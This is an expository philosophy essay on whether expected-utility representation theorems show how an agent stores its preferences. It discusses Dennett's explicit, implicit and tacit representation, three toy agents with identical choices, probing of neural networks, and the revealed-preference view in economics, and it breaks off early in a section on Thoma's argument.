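# Do representation theorems show how an agent's preferences are stored?

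## What a representation theorem proves and what it leaves open

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices, especially when it does not know how things will turn out. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. In expected utility theory, the standard form of decision theory, each outcome has a utility, a number representing how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and a rational agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

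Nobody has ever observed a utility, so theorists had to explain what the numbers mean. Several did so by proving representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences obey certain rules, or axioms, then one can assign numbers so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known one in 1944, and Leonard Savage and Ethan Bolker later proved others. Whether these theorems show anything about how an agent stores its preferences, such as that a rational agent must keep a table of utilities and consult it before acting, depends on exactly what the proofs establish.

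### Preferences and rankings

A representation theorem starts with a preference relation, which specifies, for any two options, whether the agent ranks the first at least as high as the second. An agent strictly prefers tea to coffee if it ranks tea at least as high as coffee but does not rank coffee at least as high as tea. It is indifferent between them if it ranks each at least as high as the other.

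Two conditions make such a relation an orderly ranking. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity requires that if tea ranks at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, then tea ranks at least as high as water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the usual defence of transitivity, the "money pump". Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. Starting with water, it will swap the water for coffee, swap the coffee for tea, and then pay a few pence to swap the tea for water. It now has water again but less money, and it can repeat the same trades.

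If there are finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee that numbers can represent the order of an agent's preferences. If an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe that ranking, and so do 100, 0 and −8. At the start of the 20th century, the "ordinalists", including Vilfredo Pareto, thought that utilities could have no meaning beyond this order. If they were right, expected utility would be meaningless, because utilities that put the drinks in the same order can rank gambles differently. If tea, coffee and water have utilities 1, 0.9 and 0, coffee for sure has a higher expected utility than an even chance of tea or water, by 0.9 to 0.5. If the utilities are 1, 0.1 and 0, the gamble has the higher expected utility, by 0.5 to 0.1.

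### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The way out, which Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 and von Neumann later found again, was to look at preferences among gambles as well as among drinks. An outcome is one of the things the agent may end up with. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, and the prize in a lottery may itself be a ticket for another lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent has preferences over all such lotteries, and they asked what those preferences must be like for expected utility to describe them. Their axioms are these:

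- Completeness and transitivity, as above, now for all lotteries.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between B for sure and a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- Independence: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, it still does so after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery C.

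The theorems also require the agent to treat two lotteries alike whenever both give the same prizes with the same overall probabilities, even if one draw has more stages than the other. The textbook chapter *Preference* lists this as a separate axiom called Reduction.

The theorem is then as follows. Let there be finitely many outcomes. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that for any two lotteries L and M

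the agent ranks L at least as high as M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's probability in L times its utility. Such a *u* is a utility function for the agent.

Many real people fail the condition, usually because they violate Independence. In one version of a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais, there are a hundred numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, while the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people switch to the larger prize. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34·*u*($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·*u*($2,500) + 0.01·*u*($0), and the second requires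 it to be smaller. People who choose this way still have preferences, and something inside them still produces those preferences. So having preferences, in whatever form, cannot depend on having a utility function in the theorem's sense.

### Utilities for tea, coffee and water

For an agent who does satisfy the axioms, a theorist can work out the numbers from the preferences. Let the agent prefer tea to coffee and coffee to water, and let it be indifferent between a coffee for sure and a gamble that gives tea with probability 0.6 and water otherwise. Two numbers are free, much as someone who designs a thermometer is free to call freezing point 0 and boiling point 100. Set *u*(tea) = 1 and *u*(water) = 0. The gamble's expected utility is

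0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Since the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the coffee, *u*(coffee) must be 0.6 as well.

The method can also assign utilities outside the range between the two fixed points. If the same agent prefers hot chocolate to tea, and is indifferent between tea for sure and an even chance of hot chocolate or water, then half of *u*(hot chocolate) equals 1, so hot chocolate gets 2. In each step the theorist uses the expected utility rule backwards, from preferences to utilities. *Preference* defends this apparently circular procedure as ordinary measurement, which always relies on some assumption about how the hidden quantity relates to what one can observe. The method can fail for an agent who breaks the axioms, because there may be no number that fits the agent's preferences.

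Now multiply everything by 100, so that tea, coffee and water get 100, 60 and 0. Or multiply by 40 and add 10, which gives 50, 34 and 10. The expected utilities of four options come out like this:

| Option | Tea 1, coffee 0.6, water 0 | Tea 100, coffee 60, water 0 | Tea 50, coffee 34, water 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of tea or coffee | 0.8 | 80 | 42 |
| Tea with probability 0.7, else water | 0.7 | 70 | 38 |
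| Coffee for sure | 0.6 | 60 | 34 |
| Even chance of tea or water | 0.5 | 50 | 30 |

The lotteries are in the same order in each column, and this would be true of any other lotteries. If *u′* = *a*·*u* + *b*, then the new expected utility of every lottery is *a* times the old one plus *b*, because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1. As long as *a* is positive, the order stays the same, so no choice changes.

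A change of this kind is a positive affine transformation (many authors write "positive linear"). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that these are the only changes that preserve the agent's preferences over gambles, which is why a utility function is usually called "unique up to positive affine transformation". Squaring the first set of utilities gives 1, 0.36 and 0, which keeps the drinks in order but puts coffee below an even chance of tea or water, and this agent ranks coffee above it. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C is meaningless, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences stay the same, so on every scale in the table the step from coffee up to tea is two thirds of the step from water up to coffee.

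If an agent did have a number for coffee stored inside it, the theorem could not be used to work out whether that number was 0.6, 60 or 34. The agent's preferences also don't show how strongly it feels overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank everything identically, lotteries included. The same family of utility functions describes both, even though the options run from living hell to a dream come true for one and only from bad to quite bad for the other.

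### Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from lotteries with given probabilities, but most decisions do not come with probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage therefore started from acts, states and outcomes. States are ways the world might be that the agent cannot control, such as rain or no rain. An act determines which outcome the agent gets in each state. For instance, going for a stroll without an umbrella leads to a miserable wet walk if it rains and a very comfortable one if it does not.

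Savage derived credences (an agent's degrees of belief) and utilities from preferences among acts alone. Someone who strictly prefers betting on heads to betting on tails for the same prize, and does not care about the coin for its own sake, presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage's axioms extend this comparison to a full ranking of events by likelihood, and then to numerical probabilities. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function unique up to positive affine transformation, such that the agent ranks acts by their expected utility.

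Savage's theorem requires a very rich set of acts. For every outcome, there must be an act that produces it in every state, so some act must produce a wet stroll even in dry weather. Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that brings her great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. The agent must have preferences about all of these acts. Much of the preference relation therefore concerns options that no agent will ever face, and it is hard to believe that a real agent stores its attitude to each one.

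Richard Jeffrey's theory does without these acts. The objects of preference are propositions, such as that it rains tomorrow or that the agent orders tea, and the agent has both credences and desires about them. The desirability of a proposition *p* is the average of the desirabilities of the different ways *p* could be true, each weighted by its probability given *p*:

Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*pᵢ*) · P(*pᵢ* | *p*).

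If ordering tea might bring a hot cup or a lukewarm one, the desirability of ordering lies between the desirabilities of those two outcomes, closer to that of the one more likely given that the agent orders. Bolker proved the representation theorem for this framework. Its most distinctive axiom, Averaging, requires that if *p* and *q* cannot both be true, "*p* or *q*" never ranks above both or below both.

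Bolker's theorem gives a far less unique representation than Savage's. The same preference relation can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. Some economists consider this a serious defect because they want to infer beliefs from preferences. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this is how it should be, and restores uniqueness by adding a second relation, "more likely than", with its own axioms. That relation adds facts about belief that the preference relation doesn't contain. So an agent's preferences can fail to settle even which of two propositions the agent thinks more likely, which is a much coarser question than what form the belief takes in the agent.

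### Two meanings of "represent"

The word "represent" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. A theorist can represent preferences by assigning numbers whose order matches the order of the preferences, and an agent's mind can represent preferences by storing them in some form. Fishburn uses the first meaning in *Utility Theory*, which describes the subject as studying assumptions that let preferences "be represented in numerically useful ways". The numbers a theorist assigns need not be stored in the agent, just as a pencil 19 centimetres long has no 19 in it. *Preference* warns against thinking of credences as "little numbers written in the head", and adds that the same goes for utilities.

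In the other sense, a representation is something inside a system that stands for something else and that the system uses. A shop's till, for example, stores a price for each item and looks it up when the cashier scans the item. If an engineer changes the stored price of coffee, the till charges a different amount. An agent's utility for coffee would be a representation in this sense if the agent had an inner state that stood for the value of coffee and used it when choosing.

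The theorems use only the first meaning. Their premises concern how the agent ranks options, and their conclusion is that a function with a certain property exists. It exists in the mathematical sense, so it needs no location and has no effects. The proofs contain no term for a memory, a process or a cause, and deduction from the axioms can't introduce one.

Decision theorists usually express this limit with the words "as if". According to another encyclopedia entry, *Decision Theory*, rational agents merely act as if they maximise expected utility. They need not think of themselves as doing so, or even have the concept.

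Suppose three agents have exactly the preferences in the tea and coffee example. The first has the numbers 1, 0.6 and 0 in memory and computes averages. The second does the same with 50, 34 and 10. The third has no entry for the value of any drink. It uses an exchange rule, replacing every chance of a coffee with six tenths of that chance of a tea, and then picks the option with the best chance of tea. The theorem applies to all three in the same way because they have the same preference relation. The exchange rule may just be the utility of coffee stored in another form, but that depends on what counts as storing a value, explicitly or less directly, and the axioms do not help settle that.

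Drawing conclusions about an agent's mind from a representation theorem requires further premises. *Preference* sets out the standard argument that rational agents maximise expected utility. Rational preferences satisfy the axioms, and by the theorem some utility function then represents them. The argument also needs the premise that this function is the agent's true utility function. Thoma finds the same gap in attempts to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour. Choices must mostly reflect preferences, and preferences must mostly obey the axioms. The derived probabilities and utilities must also correspond to what the agent actually believes and wants, although other descriptions of the same preferences may be available.

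In reply to this worry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that an agent's preferences might be quite disconnected from her real beliefs and desires, but suggest that the best explanation of preferences that fit expected utility is that credences and utilities determine them. This is reasonable, but it is an argument from explanation and needs support beyond the theorem. It also doesn't show how preferences are stored, since an agent might really want tea more than coffee, to exactly the degree the numbers indicate, without storing a separate entry for either drink.

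The preferences that a representation theorem starts from can also be interpreted in different ways. They may be dispositions to choose, or judgements about which option is better. Most philosophers take them to be judgements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person's choice does not always reveal such a judgement. Someone who wrongly thinks the banana on offer is made of wax will take the apple, but her choice does not show that she prefers apples to real bananas. If preferences are judgements, there is something mental behind the choices from the start, but the theorems take those judgements as given and do not show how the agent stores them.

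There are four main positions on what, if anything, these results show about how an agent's preferences are encoded, that is, about the physical or computational form of whatever produces them. On the behavioural view, preferences and utilities only describe patterns of choice, so there is no further fact about them to find inside the agent. Interpretationists hold that an agent really has beliefs and desires, but that having them consists in being best interpreted as having them, whatever its inner workings. Realists hold that utilities and credences are psychological quantities that exist apart from preferences and help to cause them. The storage view makes the stronger claim that the agent contains explicit representations of utilities or values, which are distinct inner states that other processes read when it chooses.

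## What it means to store a preference explicitly, implicitly or tacitly

Whether an agent stores its preferences depends partly on what counts as storing something. A shop's till with a list of prices in its memory clearly stores them. A pocket calculator is a harder case, because it displays 4 when someone enters 2 + 2 but contains no list of sums. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed the calculator in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982) and distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation.

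### Dennett's distinction

Dennett's definition of explicit representation, which Chandler (2000) quotes in *On Being Inexplicit*, requires a physically structured object in the functionally relevant place in the system. The object must belong to a set of elements that have an interpretation, as words or numerals do, and the system must have some mechanism for reading it. The price of coffee in the till's memory meets all these conditions. A price list left in the drawer under the till does not, because the till cannot read it.

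A system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from what it represents explicitly. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer 2016) gives the example of a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears", and so implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Similarly, an agent that stores "tea over coffee", "coffee over water" and the rule of transitivity implicitly represents "tea over water". Chandler doubts that implicit information can explain what a system does unless the system can derive it. This seems right, since any set of stored statements has endless consequences, and most will never affect anything.

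The calculator illustrates tacit representation. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results, but it does not explicitly represent the rules of arithmetic. Its engineers arranged the circuits to conform to those rules. Spitzer adds that if a calculator worked from a table of sums, the entries would be explicit representations, because the calculator would use them as such.

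Dennett admitted that he had given "tacit" only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition", one that points at examples. Some people would not call such cases representation at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, was unhappy with the word "representation" even when it was qualified as "implicit". Spitzer defends applying the word to these cases, using the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, on which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. Circuits designed to do arithmetic plausibly meet both conditions. Chandler also appeals to function, arguing that planets do not tacitly represent the laws of their own orbits because their motion has no function. By the same reasoning, a river has no tacit preference for low ground.

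### The chess program and its queen

In Dennett's best-known example, he heard a designer of chess programs say of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant anything like the designer's sentence. The program chose queen moves as if it ranked them above the alternatives, but no one could point to a place where it stored that ranking.

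In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asked how this could happen. He first set aside an uninteresting case, in which the program might contain a rule for deploying whichever piece currently has the highest rating, and the queen might have that rating early in most games. The running system would then construct the goal "deploy the queen", even though the program's text never mentions queens. This goal is an ordinary explicit representation that exists only while the system needs it. So to find out what a system represents, one has to examine the states it goes through while running.

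If the system never constructs such a goal, the information could still be present in what Cummins calls an "inexplicit" form. It could lie in the order in which the program does things. Suppose the program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well. Suppose also that the scoring rewards aggressive moves, which are hard to make in the opening. The program will then turn to the queen too soon in most games. Similarly, if a drinks robot checks for tea, then coffee, then water, and takes the first drink it finds, its ranking is the order of those steps.

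The information could also lie partly in the agent's surroundings. Cummins imagines directions to his house that consist only of turns and landmarks, such as a neighbour's parked car. The directions lead to the right place without stating where it is, and they fail if the neighbour moves the car. A chess program that is bad at controlling the centre of the board might regularly lose control to good opponents, who then force it to bring out its queen early. Cummins says that early queen deployment is then really the opponent's goal. An agent that always takes the drink nearest the door would seem to prefer tea if a canteen kept its tea there, and the staff could reverse this apparent preference by moving the urns.

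Finally, the program might contain an instruction to get its queen out early and just execute it. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled but does not know any rule about stretching. The chess program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it can use them as premises and might revise them in the light of evidence. It cannot use or revise an instruction in these ways if it merely executes it. Cummins therefore denies that the program believes it should get its queen out early, although its programmer may well believe it.

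Chandler prefers to call this a tacit desire. On his account, the program wants its queen out because bringing it out is a function of how the program plays. This works if someone designed the program to bring out the queen, but less well if early queen moves are a side effect of a scoring method meant for later in the game, since side effects are not usually functions. Anyone who attributes tacit preferences to an agent has to say which regular results of its behavior it wants, and it's easy to make that choice after the fact.

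### Facts and procedures

Artificial intelligence researchers used to argue about a similar contrast between "declarative" knowledge, which a system holds as statements, and "procedural" knowledge, which it holds as a way of doing something. Cummins gives the example of appliance repair. A novice believes that an appliance won't start if it is unplugged, and infers that she should check the plug. An expert has the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, check the plug." The researchers eventually agreed that the choice between the two forms was a matter of programming convenience.

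Cummins thinks this misses something, because the expert and the novice know different things. The expert knows what to do, while the novice has to work it out, so the novice will be slower and make different mistakes. Storing the expert's rule in memory, where the system can consult it, also differs from executing it as part of the program.

An agent could store the statement "tea is better than coffee", or it could run the instruction "if tea and coffee are on offer, take tea". Either would lead it to take the tea. If the agent can reason from statements to actions, it could also use the statement to write a shopping list or to decide how far to walk to a better café, while the instruction only lets it choose between tea and coffee.

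### Kirsh on ease of use

Dennett's definition mixes an idea about structure, that there is a distinct physical object, with an idea about use, that something can read the object. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, shows that philosophers disagree about which of these matters. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn emphasised structure. They held that explicit content requires a symbol with its own form, and Fodor held that beliefs and desires must take this form to cause anything.

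The cognitive scientist David Kirsh disagreed in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990). He thought people were unknowingly basing their idea of explicitness on written words. A word on a page has a definite location, keeps its meaning when someone moves it, has a definite meaning, and is immediately available to a reader. Kirsh thought immediate availability mattered most, and that explicitness is mainly about how quickly a system can get at information and use it. In one of his examples, the numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but most people have to do some work to get the number from the phrase. Someone who has memorised the powers of 5 has to do hardly any, so what is explicit for one agent may not be explicit for another.

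Kirsh counted information as explicit only if a system can extract it in constant time, so that the work does not grow with the size of what the system has to read. Chandler points out that interpreting a formula of standard logic takes longer than that. Kirsh's requirement would therefore exclude many of the sentence-like mental symbols that Fodor regarded as the clearest cases of explicit representation. The philosopher Andy Clark added a second dimension, the variety of ways in which a system can use the information.

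Steiner thinks this approach confuses having a representation with having access to it. A part of the visual system might contain a distinct, active state that the rest of the mind cannot reach, and it would be odd to deny for that reason alone that the visual system explicitly represents anything. The approach also blurs the difference between information that a system could retrieve and what it is using now. Steiner's own proposal requires a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying the content. The structure may be spread over many neurons, some of which may also help to carry other contents, but the same complete set cannot carry two contents at once. *Explicitness with psychological ground* takes a middle position by keeping a structural requirement but allowing explicitness to come in degrees.

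### Three agents with the same preferences

These disagreements are easier to assess with agents whose workings are completely known. Take the preferences from the earlier example, with utilities of 1 for tea, 0.6 for coffee and 0 for water. If every probability is a whole percentage, there are 5,151 possible lotteries over the three drinks and 13,263,825 pairs of different lotteries. Three agents, called Averager, Lookup and Balance, make the same choice in every pair.

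Averager keeps the numbers 1, 0.6 and 0 in memory. To choose between two options, it retrieves these numbers, calculates the expected utility of each option, holds the two results briefly and picks the option with the larger one. Offered coffee for sure or a gamble that gives tea with probability 0.7 and water otherwise, it calculates 0.6 for the coffee and 0.7 for the gamble, so it takes the gamble.

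Lookup does no arithmetic. Its memory contains a table that lists the better option, or a tie, for each of the 13,263,825 pairs. To choose between coffee and the 0.7 chance of tea, it finds the entry for that pair, which lists the gamble as better, and takes the gamble.

Balance has three wires, one for each drink. Each wire receives the difference between the two options' probabilities of that drink and multiplies it by a fixed strength, which is 1 for tea, 0.6 for coffee and 0 for water. The three signals then merge, and a switch responds only to whether the total is above or below zero. For coffee against the gamble, the differences are −0.7 for tea, +1 for coffee and −0.3 for water, so the total is

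1 × (−0.7) + 0.6 × 1 + 0 × (−0.3) = −0.1.

The total is negative, so Balance takes the gamble. It always agrees with Averager, because subtracting the probabilities first and then weighting them gives the difference between the two expected utilities:

Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) · *uᵢ* = EU(L) − EU(M).

Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the probabilities of drink *i* in the lotteries L and M, and *uᵢ* is its utility.

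Balance never calculates the value of either option. Its total is 0.6 when it compares coffee with water, but 0.1 when it compares coffee with an even chance of tea or water, so the total does not represent the value of coffee.

On every view, Averager stores its utility for coffee explicitly, because that utility is a distinct item in memory that another process reads and that the agent can use immediately.

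By Spitzer's reasoning about a calculator with a table of sums, each entry in Lookup's table explicitly represents a comparison between two lotteries. No entry gives the utility of coffee. That utility is at most implicit, since it follows from the entries together with the expected utility rule. Averager stores utilities explicitly and has to derive comparisons from them each time. So an agent can explicitly store either its preference relation or its utilities without storing the other.

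Balance is a disputed case. The strength of the coffee wire clearly has something to do with the value of coffee, but the views above lead to different conclusions about what:

- By Dennett's definition the utility of coffee is probably tacit. The wire transmits a signal, and no mechanism reads its strength. Spitzer would still call this a representation.
- Cummins would probably say that Balance executes its weighting without representing it, since the strength is not available to it as a premise.
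- Fodor would find no symbol. But Pylyshyn's stated condition, which Steiner quotes, asks only for a mapping between rules in some standard notation and physical states of the system. "Coffee counts for 0.6" maps neatly onto the coffee wire.
- On the ease-of-use view, information in the strengths of connections can be explicit if a system can readily use it. Balance uses the strength of the coffee wire in every choice that involves coffee, without any delay, but has only one use for it.
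- Steiner denies that connection strengths explicitly represent anything when the same connections store many contents at once, as they typically do in a neural network. In Balance each wire serves a single drink, so this objection does not apply. It remains unclear whether a permanent wire has an "occurrence" in the sense that Steiner requires.

If Balance ran on a laptop, the laptop would have the number 0.6 in memory, and its processor would fetch it for every choice. Cummins discusses the same situation for chess. The program file may be on a disk, but the software that runs the program reads the file, and the chess system does not. By this reasoning, the stored 0.6 is a representation for the laptop and not for Balance. We therefore have to decide where an agent ends and the machinery that runs it begins before we ask whether the agent stores a utility.

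Balance does more than behave as if coffee had a utility. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Martin Davies for a notion of tacit knowledge that is weaker than explicitly representing a rule but stronger than merely conforming to it. Balance and Lookup have the same preferences but work differently. Lookup conforms to the rule that a coffee is worth 0.6 of a tea because each of its millions of entries happens to be right, whereas in Balance a single wire sets the weight of coffee in every choice.

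### Four tests

The argument over Balance is partly about the word "explicit", and no experiment will settle that part. It is more useful to ask separate questions about whatever state is supposed to carry a utility:

- Is there a distinct state that could carry it?
- Can an observer decode the utility from what is inside the agent?
- Do other processes in the agent read the state?
- Does altering the state alter the agent's choices in the way that a change of utility predicts?

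For the utility of coffee, the answers are as follows.

| Test | Averager | Lookup | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct state | Yes, an item in memory | No, only comparisons | Yes, the strength of a wire |
| Decoding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading by other processes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Altering | Yes | No | Yes |

Decoding is the weakest of these tests, because even Lookup passes it. Lookup's table has 101 entries that compare coffee for sure with a gamble that gives tea with probability *p* and water otherwise. The entry for *p* = 0.6 records a tie, so the utility of coffee is 0.6. An observer who starts in the middle and halves the range each time needs to check at most seven entries. A theorist works out utilities from an agent's choices in the same way, except that the observer reads the choices from a table. This procedure works on any agent whose internal states reveal enough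 of its preferences, and the observer may be the first to calculate that the utility is 0.6.

Researchers use a form of decoding, called probing, on real systems. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for a broad range of human chess concepts in a neural network that had learned to play chess well, and reported when in training and where in the network these appeared. A probe is typically a simple statistical model trained to predict a concept from the network's internal activity. Keeping the probe simple makes it less likely that the probe computes the concept itself, a restriction similar to Kirsh's limit on computation. But a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information when it picks a move.

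The altering test distinguishes Lookup from Averager and Balance. If an engineer raises Averager's number for coffee from 0.6 to 0.8, it will start to choose coffee over a 0.7 chance of tea. Raising the strength of Balance's coffee wire to 0.8 changes the same choices. Lookup has nothing comparable to adjust, so an engineer would have to rewrite about 916,000 entries to give it the preferences of an agent with a utility of 0.8 for coffee.

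If the engineer changed only the entry comparing coffee with a 0.7 chance of tea, Lookup would choose coffee from that pair. But it would still choose the 0.7 chance of tea over a 0.65 chance, and the 0.65 chance over coffee. These preferences would be cyclic, so no utility function would fit them. This is the effect we would expect if the entry stores a single comparison rather than a utility.

The tests can also expose a state that has no effect. If someone copies a file containing "tea 1, coffee 0.6, water 0" into Lookup's memory, where no process reads it, the file is distinct and easy to decode, but editing it would change nothing. The altering test is too easy to pass by itself. Making a rubber band thinner predictably makes it stretch further, but the band does not represent how far it should stretch. The strongest evidence for explicit storage would therefore be a state that passes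 all four tests.

None of the tests should require particular numbers, since a copy of Balance with strengths of 50, 34 and 10 would make all the same choices. In that copy, raising the coffee wire from 34 to 42 would have the same effect as raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 in the original. An investigator should look for a set of states whose differences are in the right proportions.

### "Explicit" in computer science

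Computer scientists who work on preferences often use "explicit" in a different sense. For them, an explicit representation of a preference relation lists every comparison, and they usually mention it to explain why it is impractical. If a meal has ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it is hot and whether it contains meat, there are 1,024 possible meals and 523,776 pairs, which is too many to ask anyone to compare. People normally express their preferences in general statements that each cover many cases.

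Compact preference languages make such statements precise enough for a computer to use. A well-known one is the CP-net, or conditional preference network, which Craig Boutilier and other computer scientists introduced in 1999. Its statements hold "other things being equal", and a preference about one feature may depend on another. For example:

- Tea is better than coffee.
- With tea, milk is better than no milk.
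- With coffee, no milk is better than milk.

These three statements rank all four possible drinks. Tea with milk ranks above black tea by the statement about milk in tea. Black tea ranks above black coffee because tea is better than coffee and neither has milk. Black coffee ranks above coffee with milk by the last statement. The other three of the six pairs follow by transitivity.

CP-nets do not always produce a complete ranking. If a CP-net contains only the statements that tea is better than coffee and that a biscuit is better than no biscuit, it does not determine how coffee with a biscuit ranks against tea without one. An agent with only these preferences would violate Completeness, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would not apply to it.

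In the computer scientists' sense, Lookup is the only one of the three agents with an explicit representation of its preferences, and Averager has a compact one. In Dennett's sense, Averager's three numbers are fully explicit. The statements of a CP-net stored in an agent's memory would also be explicit in this sense, and the ranking that follows from them would be implicit. An agent can store utilities without listing all its preferences, as Averager does when it gets its 13,263,825 comparisons from three stored numbers and a rule for combining them. No realistic agent has room for a full list, least of all over the enormous set of acts in Savage's theorem, and the two usages can lead people to treat this as an argument against stored utilities, when it counts only against agents like Lookup.

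## The behavioural view: utilities only describe choices

An economist can predict what Averager, Lookup and Balance will order without knowing which is which. All three make the same choices, so the same utility function fits them all. On the behavioural view, a utility function is only for fitting choices. Saying that an agent prefers tea to coffee means that it chooses tea when it can have either, or would if it had the chance. Its utilities summarise many such facts in a few numbers.

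### Revealed preference and "mindless economics"

In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from the theory of consumer demand, because most economists thought nobody could measure it. He started from conditions on purchases alone. Roughly, if someone buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she should not buy B on another occasion when she could have afforded A. Houthakker strengthened this condition in 1950 and showed that anyone who meets it buys as if she were maximising a utility function. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite set of choices. These results became known as revealed preference theory. They are representation theorems that begin one step earlier than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, with choices instead of preferences. Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that economists now use them to estimate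 a utility function from observed choices and then predict choices they have not observed.

The most uncompromising defence of this approach is *The Case for Mindless Economics*, by the Princeton economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005). They were responding to critics who wanted to test economic models against psychology and brain data. They replied that economics and psychology have different subjects. In their view, a model of consumer choice only predicts what people will choose, so discoveries about what happens in people's heads cannot refute it. A reviewer at Econlib (2006), an economics website, found the basic point sensible, since nobody would accept that a study of cats had disproved a theorem about prime numbers, but thought that Gul and Pesendorfer took it too far.

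They wrote that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous, a statement quoted by Moscati (2021) in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*. They also held, according to Dietrich and List (2016) in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, that only evidence about choices should count for or against an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory.

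By this standard, the three sets of utilities for tea, coffee and water in the earlier table are the same theory. In economics, "this agent is an Averager" and "this agent is a Lookup" are also equivalent. The question of whether an agent stores its utilities therefore does not arise within the theory, and more choice data would not change that.

The behavioural view requires the claim that preferences, as economists use the word, are nothing more than patterns of choice. This is stronger than the claim that choices are the only evidence economists should use, which someone could accept and still think that preferences are states of mind. Dietrich and List point out that the phrase "revealed preference" suggests this, because it implies that behaviour reveals something other than behaviour.

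### Defending the view without behaviourism

Psychologists largely abandoned behaviourism after Noam Chomsky attacked it in 1959, so a defence of the behavioural view that relied on it would persuade few people now. Clarke, in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, argues that economists don't need behaviourism. He separates the idea that preferences are shorthand for choices from several other broadly positivist doctrines. He thinks most of those doctrines are problematic, but that the shorthand idea doesn't imply them and can be defended without them. The idea is then a claim about what a technical term means. Beck, who opposes the view, gives the fair example of an economist who tells a waiter that she prefers red wine, meaning something about her state of mind, but uses "prefer" at work for a pattern of choices.

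In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) argues that the view's main attraction is that it lets theorists treat the causes of choice as a black box. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. Researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons, which presumably choose differently from people. The same mathematics applies to any agent whose choices are consistent. Moscati agrees about these benefits but complains that Thoma does not discuss the drawbacks. When people systematically break the axioms, as in Allais's example, an economist may have to study the causes of their choices to understand why.

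The view also seems to make preferences useless as explanations. If preferring coffee just is choosing it, "she chose coffee because she prefers it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes the wrong account of explanation. On a unificationist account, we explain a fact by fitting it into a pattern that covers many other facts. Thoma quotes a similar idea from Little, who in 1949 compared the economist's description of market behaviour to a map of England. The map is based only on the terrain, yet it explains the terrain. Similarly, a single purchase makes more sense once we see where it fits in a wider pattern. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, since a map doesn't explain how the terrain formed.

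Vredenburgh (2024), in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, makes the bolder claim that behavioural preferences can explain choices causally when they are multiply realisable, meaning that different inner workings could produce the same preferences. For example, Averager, Lookup and Balance all take a 0.7 chance of tea over a coffee, and the preference they share explains this more generally than a description of one agent's wires or another's table. Behavioural preferences can also explain well when the environment is a significant cause of the behaviour, as it is for an agent that always takes the drink nearest the door. This defence allows that agents have inner workings but treats their form as unimportant.

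### Thoma's argument against preferences as mental causes

Most philosophers of decision theory reject the behavioural view because they want the theory to explain choices by what someone wants and believes, as ordinary explanations do. Thoma argues that the theory can't explain choices this way directly, even if preferences are states of mind.

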